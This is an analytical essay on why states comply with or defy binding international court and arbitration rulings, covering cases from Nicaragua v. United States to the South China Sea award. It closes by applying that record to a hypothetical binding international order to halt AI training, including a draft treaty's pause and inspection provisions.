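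On 3 November 1986 the UN General Assembly called for full compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions. Only El Salvador and Israel voted with the United States. The Assembly repeated the call in each of the next three years, and the United States ignored it.

Congress ended military aid to the Contras in February 1988, after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials had secretly funded them with money from arms sales to Iran. A regional peace plan had also made the aid harder to defend. Other aid continued until the Sandinistas lost the election of February 1990 to Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States supported. The Contras disbanded that summer. The United States therefore stopped, as the Court had ordered, but about four years late and mostly for other reasons.

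Nicaragua ended its reparation claim against the United States in September 1991, giving up "all further right of action based on the case", according to an ICJ press release (1991). Its letter cited agreements with the United States on economic, commercial and technical development, according to *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. The political scientist Richard Heydarian presents this as a belated success in *Can China Really Ignore International Law?*, published in The National Interest. In his account, the United States refused to pay $370.2 million in damages but later gave Chamorro's government a larger aid package.

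But the judges never set that sum. Nicaragua had asked for it as a minimum interim payment, and they declined to award it. Aid is also discretionary, and the United States gave this money to a government it liked after one it disliked had lost power. Nicaragua was free to waive its claim, so the United States no longer owed reparation after 1991, but it had not complied with the part of the judgment that required it to pay.

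### The South China Sea award

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reefs and rocks about 200 kilometres from the Philippines. China took control of it in 2012 after a standoff between the two countries' ships, and in January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the law of the sea convention. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the convention does not regulate. It also pointed out that in 2006 it had opted out of compulsory settlement for disputes over sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities.

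The five arbitrators avoided most of these exclusions by ruling on narrower questions than who owned the islands or where the boundaries lay. On 12 July 2016 they held unanimously that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea, and that none of the Spratly Islands was large enough to have its own exclusive economic zone. They also found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough and had damaged reefs by building artificial islands. They declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities. Fortune (2016) reported that the tribunal had rejected China's claims of sovereignty over the sea, but the tribunal had rejected only its claims to maritime rights.

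China called the 2016 South China Sea award "null and void". Complying would require it to leave Mischief Reef, which the arbitrators found to be within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and where China had already built an airfield. China has stayed on the reef and armed its base there.

China's conduct at Scarborough Shoal has varied with its relations with the Philippines. In October 2016 the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing and chose not to press the award. Chinese ships then let Filipinos fish around the shoal again, though not inside the lagoon. This met part of what the award required, but China presented it as a favour, which it could withdraw. Duterte later called the award a "piece of paper". His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., has relied on the award since 2022, and Filipinos' access to the shoal has become worse.

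| Date | Events at Scarborough Shoal |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | China places a 300-metre floating barrier, and the Philippine coastguard cuts it |
| April 2024 | Chinese ships damage Philippine vessels with water cannon |
| November 2024 | China declares baselines for a territorial sea around the shoal |
| August 2025 | A Chinese warship and a Chinese coastguard ship collide while chasing a Philippine vessel |
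| September 2025 | China announces a nature reserve on part of the shoal |

The baselines and the nature reserve contradict the award less directly than the barrier did, because the tribunal did not decide who owns the shoal. But if China uses the reserve to keep out Filipino fishers, it will repeat conduct that the arbitrators found unlawful. The Philippines made a code of conduct for the South China Sea a goal of its 2026 chairmanship of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, so ten years after the award it is still negotiating over conduct on which it has already won a ruling.

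Defying the ruling hurt China diplomatically. China-US Focus noted in 2016 that China campaigned for support from governments such as Russia and Cambodia even before the ruling, which it would hardly have done if it thought the award didn't matter. The diplomatic damage has not been enough to change what its ships do.

### France's nuclear tests

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Pacific territories from 1966. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973, and on 22 June the Court voted eight to six to order provisional measures, telling France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on their territory. France did not appear. It said that its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded activities connected with national defence, and it resumed testing in July. In January 1974 it ended that acceptance.

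In June 1974 the French government announced that it would move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's series. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that France's public statements were legally binding and that the case therefore no longer had any purpose. Webb cites this ruling as an example of the Court managing the outcome of a case when a trial would be "fruitless". Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, as France never tested in the atmosphere again. But the ruling bound France only to what it had already chosen to do once it had the technology to test underground.

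### Avena and Certain Iranian Assets

A state can also refuse to comply when its security is hardly affected. In March 2004 the Court held that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate, and that the United States had to review their convictions and sentences. In May Oklahoma's governor commuted the sentence of one of them, Osbaldo Torres, partly because of the ruling. In February 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the judgment. A week later his government withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue, so the United States would not face another case of this kind.

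Texas refused to follow the president's instruction. In March 2008, in Medellín v. Texas, the US Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States under international law. But it held by six votes to three that state courts did not have to apply the judgment unless Congress passed a law, and that the president could not create such a duty alone. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August and later several others named in the judgment. In January 2009 the ICJ found that Medellín's execution had breached its order of July 2008.

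The case involved no troops or bases, and the federal government tried to comply. But the American constitution left the decision to state officials, who had little reason to care about the Court. The United States still breached the judgment, because international law treats Texas's conduct as that of the United States.

*Certain Iranian Assets* was closer to national security. American courts had held Iran responsible for attacks and let the victims collect damages from Iranian state companies. Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty, and in March 2023 the Court held that the United States had violated the rights of several of these companies. The Court also held that it had no jurisdiction over the largest claim, for about $1.75 billion held for Iran's central bank. It gave the two states 24 months to agree on compensation, after which either could ask the Court to set the amount. The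 United States had already ended the treaty in October 2018, on the day the Court, in another case, ordered it to exempt humanitarian goods from its sanctions on Iran.

### Trade barriers justified by national security

Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, for example in war "or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about who decides whether these conditions are met. The United States argues that each member decides for itself. If so, a panel could never find against a government that invoked the article.

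In April 2019, the first WTO panel to rule on the security exception rejected Russia's argument that panels could not review a state's decision to invoke it. Ukraine had complained that Russia blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and that the conflict between the two countries was one. Russia won the case and had nothing to change.

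In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most suppliers, including allies, on the ground that imports weakened industries the armed forces depend on. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States in complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, holding that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The American government said it would not let WTO panels decide what its security required. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and so could not hear the appeals. In June 2025, during his second term, Trump raised most of the duties to 50%.

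President Bush lifted his steel tariffs within weeks of a ruling in 2003. They protected the same industry as the later tariffs, but the government had not claimed a security reason for them, the Appellate Body was working, and the EU was about to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods. By 2023 the Appellate Body was no longer working, so the United States could block the ruling on the later tariffs. The security argument gave it a reason to do so, but it also blocked rulings that had nothing to do with security, so the lack of an Appellate Body probably mattered more.

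China did the same in a related case. It had retaliated against the 2018 tariffs with its own duties. A panel ruled against those duties in August 2023, and China appealed the following month. These rulings never became binding, so neither state was legally obliged to comply with them.

### Testing Allison's claim

The day before the South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016) that China would be following the precedent of other great powers if it ignored the ruling. He made one claim about the law of the sea and another about all international courts.

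According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China ignores international tribunal—as expected* (2016), Allison wrote that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever complied with a law of the sea ruling by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The court provides staff and rooms for arbitrations, and separate panels of arbitrators give the rulings. His claim was roughly correct but rested on only two earlier awards, both from 2015, over the Chagos marine reserve and the Arctic Sunrise. Russia later paid half of what it owed for the Arctic Sunrise. The claim also left out the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, whose orders to release fishing boats France and Russia had obeyed.

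Allison claimed more broadly that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council had ever accepted a court's ruling when "in their view" it infringed their sovereignty or national security interests. The words "in their view" make this hard to disprove. If a government obeys, Allison can reply that it must not have thought the ruling infringed those interests. Without these words, the claim is false. Heydarian tried to refute it with American aid to Nicaragua and Russia's release of the Arctic Sunrise, but there are better counterexamples.

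In 1953 the ICJ awarded the Minquiers and Ecrehos, groups of islets between Jersey and Normandy, to Britain, and France accepted the loss. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist it considered a national security threat, because he risked torture in India. Britain released him at once and set up a special commission to hear such appeals. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer, France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. France apologised and paid $7 million, as the ruling required. It also had to keep two of the agents on a Pacific atoll for three years, but brought both home early.

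China complied with a WTO ruling against its limits on rare earth exports, but it restricted some of the same metals again ten years later, citing national security. Rare earths are essential for magnets, electronics and weapons, and China mines most of them. The United States, the EU and Japan won the WTO case in 2014, and China removed its export quotas and duties by May 2015. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it introduced export licences for seven rare earths.

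The table covers 17 well-known rulings. It isn't a complete sample and probably overrepresents famous refusals. "Disputed" means the state denied that it had accepted jurisdiction over that kind of dispute, even if the judges disagreed.

| State | Ruling | What was at stake | Jurisdiction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nicaragua, 1986 | Support for a rebel army | Disputed | Refused |
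| United States | Steel safeguards, 2003 | Protection of an industry | Accepted | Carried out |
| United States | Avena, 2004 | Death sentences | Accepted | Mostly not carried out |
| United States | Steel tariffs, 2022 | Industry, with a security claim | Disputed | Blocked by appeal |
| United States | Certain Iranian Assets, 2023 | Compensation to an adversary | Disputed | No talks reported by October 2023 |
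| United Kingdom | Chahal, 1996 | Deportation of a suspected extremist | Accepted | Carried out |
| United Kingdom | Chagos marine reserve, 2015 | Control of waters around the islands | Disputed | Reserve stayed |
| France | Minquiers and Ecrehos, 1953 | Small islets | Accepted | Carried out |
| France | Nuclear Tests order, 1973 | Nuclear weapons | Disputed | Refused |
| France | Rainbow Warrior, 1986 | Two secret agents | Accepted | Partly carried out |
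| France | Camouco and Monte Confurco, 2000 | Fishing boats | Accepted | Carried out |
| Russia | Hoshinmaru, 2007 | A fishing boat | Accepted | Carried out |
| Russia | Arctic Sunrise, 2013 to 2017 | Protest at an oil platform | Disputed | Late and partial |
| Russia | Ukrainian naval vessels, 2019 | Captured sailors and ships | Disputed | Late |
| Russia | Ukraine, 2022 order | A war | Disputed | Refused |
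| China | Rare earths, 2014 | Strategic minerals | Accepted | Carried out |
| China | South China Sea, 2016 | Bases and control of the sea | Disputed | Refused |

Brookings (2020) makes a more cautious claim, that the strongest states are "occasionally willing" to break international law to protect interests they consider vital. This fits the table better than the claim that they never comply, though "usually willing" would be more accurate for disputes over their own military operations.

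### Power, stake and consent

The table suggests that consent to jurisdiction matters a great deal. States carried out six of the eight rulings where they accepted jurisdiction, and one more in part. Of the nine where they disputed jurisdiction on time, they fully carried out none and complied late or in part with two.

Llamzon found that how the ICJ obtained jurisdiction predicted compliance poorly, and the earlier studies that Webb summarises found a weak link or none. These findings seem to contradict the table, but those studies compared legal bases, such as a treaty clause or a special agreement, while the table records whether the losing government admitted that it had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Paulson, quoted by Webb, found that a state's willingness to appear before the Court is directly related to compliance, which agrees with the table.

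However, high stakes may themselves lead a government to object to jurisdiction, since governments have the most reason to deny consent when they already know they will not obey. The United States raised no such objection in the 2003 steel case, and China took part in the rare earths case. In every case in the table about a war, a rebel army, nuclear weapons or military bases, the state disputed jurisdiction, so the effect of the stakes can't be separated from the effect of the objection in those cases.

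The cases in between offer some evidence that consent has an effect of its own. Britain and France had accepted jurisdiction over Chahal and the Rainbow Warrior, and they mostly complied although the rulings concerned their security services. Britain disputed jurisdiction over the Chagos marine reserve and did not comply, although nobody threatened its military base there. Avena is the exception, because the United States had consented and had little at stake, but Texas had the final say and did not comply.

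Nicaragua v. United States comes closest to a direct test of compliance when the stakes are high. The United States had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, without an exception for national defence like France's. When Nicaragua, a small opponent, relied on that acceptance to challenge a covert war, the United States denied that it applied, left the case and then withdrew its acceptance. Its advance consent allowed Nicaragua to obtain a judgment, but the United States did not comply.

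Governments seem to have learned from this to limit their consent. Britain is the only permanent member that still accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. In 2016 it avoided a trial over its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, in a case brought by the Marshall Islands, only because the president's casting vote broke an eight-to-eight tie in its favour. A few months later Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers have also consented to the case.

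Power is easier to separate from the other two variables, because weaker states have faced similar stakes. Some of them defied a court without having a Security Council veto. Iran kept the American hostages in 1979, Azerbaijan kept its blockade of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and Venezuela went ahead with its elections for Guyana's Essequibo region in 2025. Libya and Nigeria withdrew from territory they had lost, but Nigeria left only under pressure from the UN and several major powers. It is hard to see who could have put the same pressure on the United States in 1986 or on China in 2016.

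## What explains compliance, and how much of it is due to bindingness?

Binding force probably explains only a modest part of states' compliance with international rulings. Much of the rest seems to occur because losing states have an interest in ending the dispute, and because governments avoid going to court over the cases they could least accept losing. The effect of binding force is hard to measure because binding judgments and non-binding opinions mostly concern different kinds of dispute, and because several explanations often fit the same case.

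### A ruling that tells both sides what to expect

In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage caused by the Alabama, a ship built in Britain and sold to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The arbitrators had no means of collecting the money, but Britain paid. In their article *Adjudicating in anarchy*, Ginsburg and Richard McAdams explain such payments with game theory, mainly a game called Hawk/Dove.

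Suppose two states claim the same territory, which is worth V to either of them, and a war over it would cost them C in total. If both insist on their claims, they fight, and each can expect half the territory's value minus half the cost of the war. If only one insists, it gets everything. If both give way, they share. A state that puts the chance of its rival insisting at p then does better to give way whenever

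p > V / C

Each state wants the other to back down, but both want to avoid war. If the disputed territory is worth 20 and a war would cost 100, a state should give way once it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to insist.

States often avoid clashing by following a convention, for example that whoever occupied a territory first keeps it. The convention fails when they disagree about who came first or what counts as occupation. A ruling can then give both sides new information about the facts or publicly pick out one answer, which game theorists call a focal point. The loser expects the winner to insist, so it gives way even though nobody forces it to. This explanation fits Peru and Chile, which agreed on the coordinates of their sea boundary about two months after the judgment.

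If the territory is worth more than the war would cost (V / C > 1), no ruling can make complying the better choice. Ginsburg and McAdams treat the use of force as the limit of what the ICJ can achieve, and Russia's refusal to suspend its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports their view. Jones reaches a similar view without the mathematics. The influences on compliance she lists include a state's need for a definitive solution, the substance of the judgment, and political pressure at home and abroad.

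In this theory, a ruling influences the parties even if they don't think the court has special authority, so a non-binding opinion could work just as well. A binding judgment may be a better focal point, because the loser can't easily claim the question is still open. Britain treated the 2019 Chagos opinion as advice it could reject, and began to negotiate only after judges had relied on the opinion in a binding judgment.

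### Reputation, honest confusion and domestic law

Governments may also comply to protect their reputation. Geisinger and Stein (2007), in *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, trace this idea to Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, but write that it has been hard to explain how the desire for esteem produces compliance. Binding force ought to matter most if this explanation is right, because a state that ignores a judgment breaks a promise, which it can deny having made when it ignores an advisory opinion. The best evidence is that states probably obeyed the ICJ's urgent orders somewhat more after the LaGrand ruling declared them binding in 2001, though the difference could be due to chance.

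Reciprocity is easier to see at the WTO, where the winner can raise tariffs if the loser does nothing. At the ICJ a state may comply because it hopes to win there itself. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica in 2018 while it was suing Colombia over Nicaraguan waters, and defying one judgment would have made it awkward to demand that Colombia obey another. But the sum was small, and that may be the only reason Nicaragua paid.

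Other researchers think that most governments mean to comply and fail mainly because of vague rules or a lack of time and resources. On this view, governments need clearer rules and practical help more than punishment. Nigeria and Cameroon fit this view well, since they have spent years on three short stretches of border where they read the judgment differently. Russia's response to the 2022 order does not, because the instruction to suspend military operations was clear. Colombia's claim that the 2022 judgment did not order its navy out of Nicaragua's waters could be an honest reading or a convenient one.

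The legal scholar Harold Koh argues that governments obey an international rule once their own courts, officials and legislators have made it part of domestic law. Oklahoma and Texas responded differently to the Avena judgment of 2004, which concerned Mexicans whom American states had sentenced to death. On 11 May 2004 the State Department's legal adviser sent Oklahoma's governor a copy and asked him to consider it carefully, according to Llamzon. Two days later an Oklahoma court halted the execution of Osbaldo Torres, and the governor then commuted his sentence. Texas carried out its executions. The judgment was equally binding on the United States in both cases, so the difference must lie with state officials and courts.

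Oklahoma's officials did not always speak of a legal duty either. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) quotes a report that the state's attorney general had earlier asked a court to delay an execution "out of courtesy" to the ICJ.

### Webb's factors

Webb looks at what happens after a judgment and names five things that affect the chances of compliance.

| Factor | How it affects compliance | Example |
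|---|---|---|
| Domestic institutions | Courts can block or undo what a government does | Germany v. Italy |
| Clarity | A vague order leaves the loser room for its own reading | Nicaragua v. Colombia, 2022 |
| Deferred compensation | Leaving the amount until later can add years | Congo v. Uganda |
| Monitoring | Nobody routinely checks final judgments | Security Council, where permanent members have a veto |
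| Third parties | Mediators and observers help the parties carry out the judgment | Cameroon v. Nigeria |

Webb illustrates the factors with cases but does not test them against one another, so their relative weight is unknown. Deferring compensation, for example, doesn't always cause a long delay. In its 2010 judgment over Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, the Court gave Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo six months to agree on an amount. They failed to, so the Court set it in June 2012. Congo waited far longer for compensation from Uganda, but that dispute concerned a war. Both states in the Diallo case had also asked for the deferral, which Webb says is common.

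It is also unclear how much monitoring by the Security Council could improve compliance. Llamzon thinks the threat of it can be enough, because El Salvador became more conciliatory after Honduras complained to the UN about its slow progress on their border. This seems to overstate the effect, since El Salvador applied for revision of the judgment eight months after Honduras had formally accused it of non-compliance, and marking the border took about four more years.

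Third parties were helping states comply with rulings long before the Nigerian case. In 1960 the ICJ upheld a boundary between Honduras and Nicaragua that the king of Spain had laid down in 1906. The following year, Nicaragua asked a committee of American states for help. The committee proposed a joint commission, and the two countries marked the border under its direction. As in later boundary cases, the losing state had already accepted help, so the commission may have made compliance easier without causing it.

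### Germany v. Italy

Germany v. Italy is the clearest case of a constitutional court blocking a government that wanted to comply. After the ICJ's 2012 judgment, Italy's parliament stopped suits against Germany over Nazi war crimes, but in 2014 the Constitutional Court let them resume. It found that state immunity would mean the "absolute sacrifice" of judicial protection, because the victims had no other remedy.

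A court in Rome later ordered enforcement against German property, including the Goethe Institute and the German historical and archaeological institutes. Germany went back to the ICJ on 29 April 2022. The next day the Italian government issued a decree setting up a compensation fund for victims of the Third Reich's crimes in Italy or against Italians. Parliament later turned the decree into law. On 6 May Germany withdrew its request for urgent measures, but not the case.

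Webb concludes that governments tend to act on judgments faster than courts do, but that in a democracy with judicial review a court can undo a government's decisions years later. Binding force probably helps to explain why the government and parliament acted in 2012 and why Germany could sue again in 2022. It was not enough for the Constitutional Court, which accepted the ICJ's reading of international law but put the constitution first. The fund may be a workable compromise, because it pays victims with Italian money and German property does not have to be sold.

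### The selection effect

High compliance may be weak evidence that rulings have power if the states in court never had much to lose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that states generally comply with treaties, with little enforcement, but they think the main reason is that most treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. They call the size of the required change the depth of cooperation, and a shallow treaty can have a perfect compliance record.

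The same problem affects courts. Suppose that 60 of 100 disputes are easy and 40 are hard, and that losing states obey 90% of rulings in the easy disputes and 20% in the hard ones. These numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two compliance rates gives a similar result.

| What reaches the court | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
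| All disputes | 60 | 40 | 54 + 8 = 62 | 62% |
| 30 hard disputes stay out | 60 | 10 | 54 + 2 = 56 | 80% |
| The same, but binding force raises obedience in hard disputes to 30% | 60 | 10 | 54 + 3 = 57 | 81% |
| Only hard disputes | 0 | 40 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 20% |

When 30 hard disputes stay out of court, the compliance rate rises by 18 percentage points even though no government behaves any better. In the third row, binding force raises compliance in the hard disputes by half, but the overall rate rises by only one more point, and states obey five fewer rulings than in the first row. If binding force kept the 30 disputes out of court, states would have to obey 80% of the rulings in the remaining ten hard disputes to match the number obeyed in the first row.

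The last row resembles the ICJ's advisory opinions, which UN bodies often request because one side would refuse a trial. Legal status has no effect on the gap between 80% and 20% in this example, though the gap looks like strong evidence for binding force. The real gap between judgments and opinions could arise in the same way, at least in part.

### Does it matter how a state consented?

If states comply mainly because they wanted the case decided, compliance should be highest when both sides agreed to go to court. Posner and Yoo found this pattern in Ginsburg and McAdams's data on the ICJ up to 2003. Losing states complied with 12 of 14 judgments (86%) when the parties had jointly submitted the dispute, 9 of 15 (60%) when a treaty clause gave the Court jurisdiction, and 4 of 10 (40%) when the case relied on general declarations accepting its jurisdiction.

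Llamzon disagrees and calls the basis of consent a poor predictor. Three of the five most troublesome judgments after 1986 came from joint submissions, including the one on the Danube dams. He also objects to counting any delay of more than a year as non-compliance, which makes Cameroon v. Nigeria a failure in the data. A gap as large as the one between 86% and 40% would arise by chance about 3% of the time under Fisher's exact test, or about 9% if Nigeria counts as having complied. The data also have no grade for 53 of the 92 disputes.

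Llamzon's evidence can't settle the matter either, because he looked only at problem cases and so can't compare compliance rates across kinds of consent. Posner and Yoo admit in a footnote that states might jointly submit only simple or low-stakes disputes. Ginsburg and McAdams found that the best predictor of compliance was whether the losing state had objected to the Court's jurisdiction before the trial. Such an objection may be a better sign of how unwilling a government is to lose than the legal basis of the case.

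Llamzon also speculates that the ICJ became more careful about its own jurisdiction after the United States rejected the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, and that this accounts for much of the improvement in compliance since. If he is right, the judges have added to the selection effect, because declining a case with doubtful jurisdiction may also keep a likely refusal to comply out of the statistics.

Posner and Yoo argue instead that tribunals work best when the judges depend on the states that appoint them, and they praise the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981 after the Tehran hostage crisis. Each government chose three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal has handled about 3,900 claims and awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. However, the United States had moved some of Iran's frozen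 assets into an account at a foreign bank, which paid the successful American claimants from it. That account seems to explain these payments better than how the governments chose the judges, and it did more to secure payment than binding force alone could have.

### Refusing, staying away and leaving

Binding force has a drawback if it drives states away from courts. A government that fears a judgment can refuse to accept jurisdiction, boycott the case or withdraw its consent to future ones. The table lists well-known cases in which a state narrowed its consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction.

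| State | Case | Took part? | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nuclear Tests | No | General acceptance, January 1974 |
| United States | Nicaragua | Left in January 1985 | General acceptance, October 1985 |
| United States | Avena | Yes | Protocol on consular disputes, March 2005 |
| Colombia | Nicaragua's claim to Caribbean waters | Yes | Pact of Bogotá, November 2012 |
| United Kingdom | Marshall Islands | Yes | Jurisdiction over most nuclear disputes, 2017 |
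| United States | Iran's case over sanctions | Yes | 1955 friendship treaty, October 2018 |
| Kenya | Somalia's maritime claim | Boycotted the 2021 hearings | General acceptance, shortly before judgment |

None of these withdrawals stopped a case already before the Court, but they kept out future ones. That leaves cases that are easier to comply with, which inflates the compliance rate. A state may withdraw even after winning, as Britain did. The table cannot show how often a defeat leads to withdrawal, because states that lose and stay attract little notice.

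Withdrawal and compliance can also go together, as when President Bush told state courts to carry out the Avena judgment and then withdrew the United States from the protocol on consular disputes. Llamzon sees this as a way for the United States to keep its reputation as a law-abiding country while avoiding further unwelcome judgments. He expects other states to follow, which would leave the Court with fewer cases and better compliance. Governments that withdraw by formal notice seem to take legal duties seriously enough to want to end them, which is some evidence that binding force matters, even though this effect doesn't show up as compliance.

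The share of states that accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction has fallen mostly because many new UN members never accepted it. Posner and Yoo count 34 accepting states in 1947 and 64 in 2004, so the number nearly doubled while UN membership more than tripled. Posner's figures on treaties, which Llamzon quotes, are stronger evidence of decline. States concluded 9.7 treaties a year with a clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction between 1946 and 1965, but only 1.3 a year between 1986 and 2004. Some later treaties may have given jurisdiction to other tribunals instead, including those for trade and the sea.

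Climate treaties allow a comparison of binding and non-binding commitments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each government sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, and almost every state joined. The binding limits probably led some states to stay out of Kyoto or leave it. But the limits applied only to industrialised countries, which was one of the main American complaints, so the two treaties differed in more than legal status.

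## What does the record suggest about a binding order to halt AI training?

A binding order to halt AI training would legally require each state to stop certain training runs, the long computations that produce or improve AI models, on its territory, including those of private companies. An international body might issue such an order after finding that AI systems had become dangerously capable, for example that they could build better versions of themselves without human help. No international body has this power. Past rulings can show which features of a halt order would make compliance easier or harder, but not how often states would comply.

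### Where things stand in late 2026

So far, companies have paused or slowed their work voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, and on 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building a more powerful one. OpenAI's leaders said the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals.

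In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he does want to slow it down. His outline for American law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

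The American and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models, and they have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these steps obliges either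 country to stop a training run.

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, with a report from a new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the panel can give orders to states. In July 2025, China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

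### A draft treaty with the power to order a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to the *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. States would have to ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval in advance from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

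The treaty itself would therefore stop the largest training runs, without a ruling. The provision closest to a halt order applies to mid-sized runs. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities, a technical body can order a pause in one run or a whole class of runs. Its director can also tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it.

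At first only the United States and China would sit on that council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, either could cancel an order to pause its own training, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block enforcement of an ICJ judgment against itself. Advance approval has the opposite effect, because a Chinese run cannot start if the American inspector refuses to sign. The two members must also agree on a director, so either could leave the post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

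A state that suspects a breach would first notify the other government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council would then decide, and could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. No court has a role in this procedure, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's models, encourages states to take disputes to the ICJ. The council acts by consensus and the accused member does not have to abstain, so it could not find against the United States or China unless that state agreed.

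Short-notice inspections have the same weakness. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after both council members had approved the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by giving both powers all the technical body's data and letting each use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

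Under the draft, if a state refuses to stop, the others should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. These measures could be used even against states that never joined. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This legal basis is doubtful because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it.

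The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let a state leave with 12 months' notice, but the state would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet and that withdrawal is hard to prevent. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on developing weapons despite UN sanctions.

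Another proposal would rely less on obedience. In October 2026, according to Nautilus, more than two dozen researchers suggested that for about ten years chipmakers should make only chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. Governments would still have to impose this on the industry. Scher and colleagues think controlling new chips is not enough, because companies could train dangerous models on the chips they already have.

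### How a halt compares with past rulings

| Feature | A halt to AI training | A ruling that shares the feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | States may have days or weeks | LaGrand order, 1999 | Arizona executed Walter LaGrand the same day |
| Strategic stake | Possibly military and economic leadership | South China Sea, 2016 | China refused |
| States that must act together | At least the United States and China | Enrica Lexie order, 2015 | India suspended its prosecution within two days |
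| Visibility of a breach | Buildings are visible, computations are not | Order to Myanmar, 2020 | Myanmar filed every report but failed to preserve evidence |
| Reversibility of the harm | States may be unable to undo it | Jadhav order, 2017 | Pakistan did not carry out the execution |
| Money as a substitute | Very unlikely | WTO cotton dispute | The United States paid Brazil for years |
| Consent in advance | Only if states join a treaty | Nicaragua, 1986 | The United States denied its consent applied and refused |

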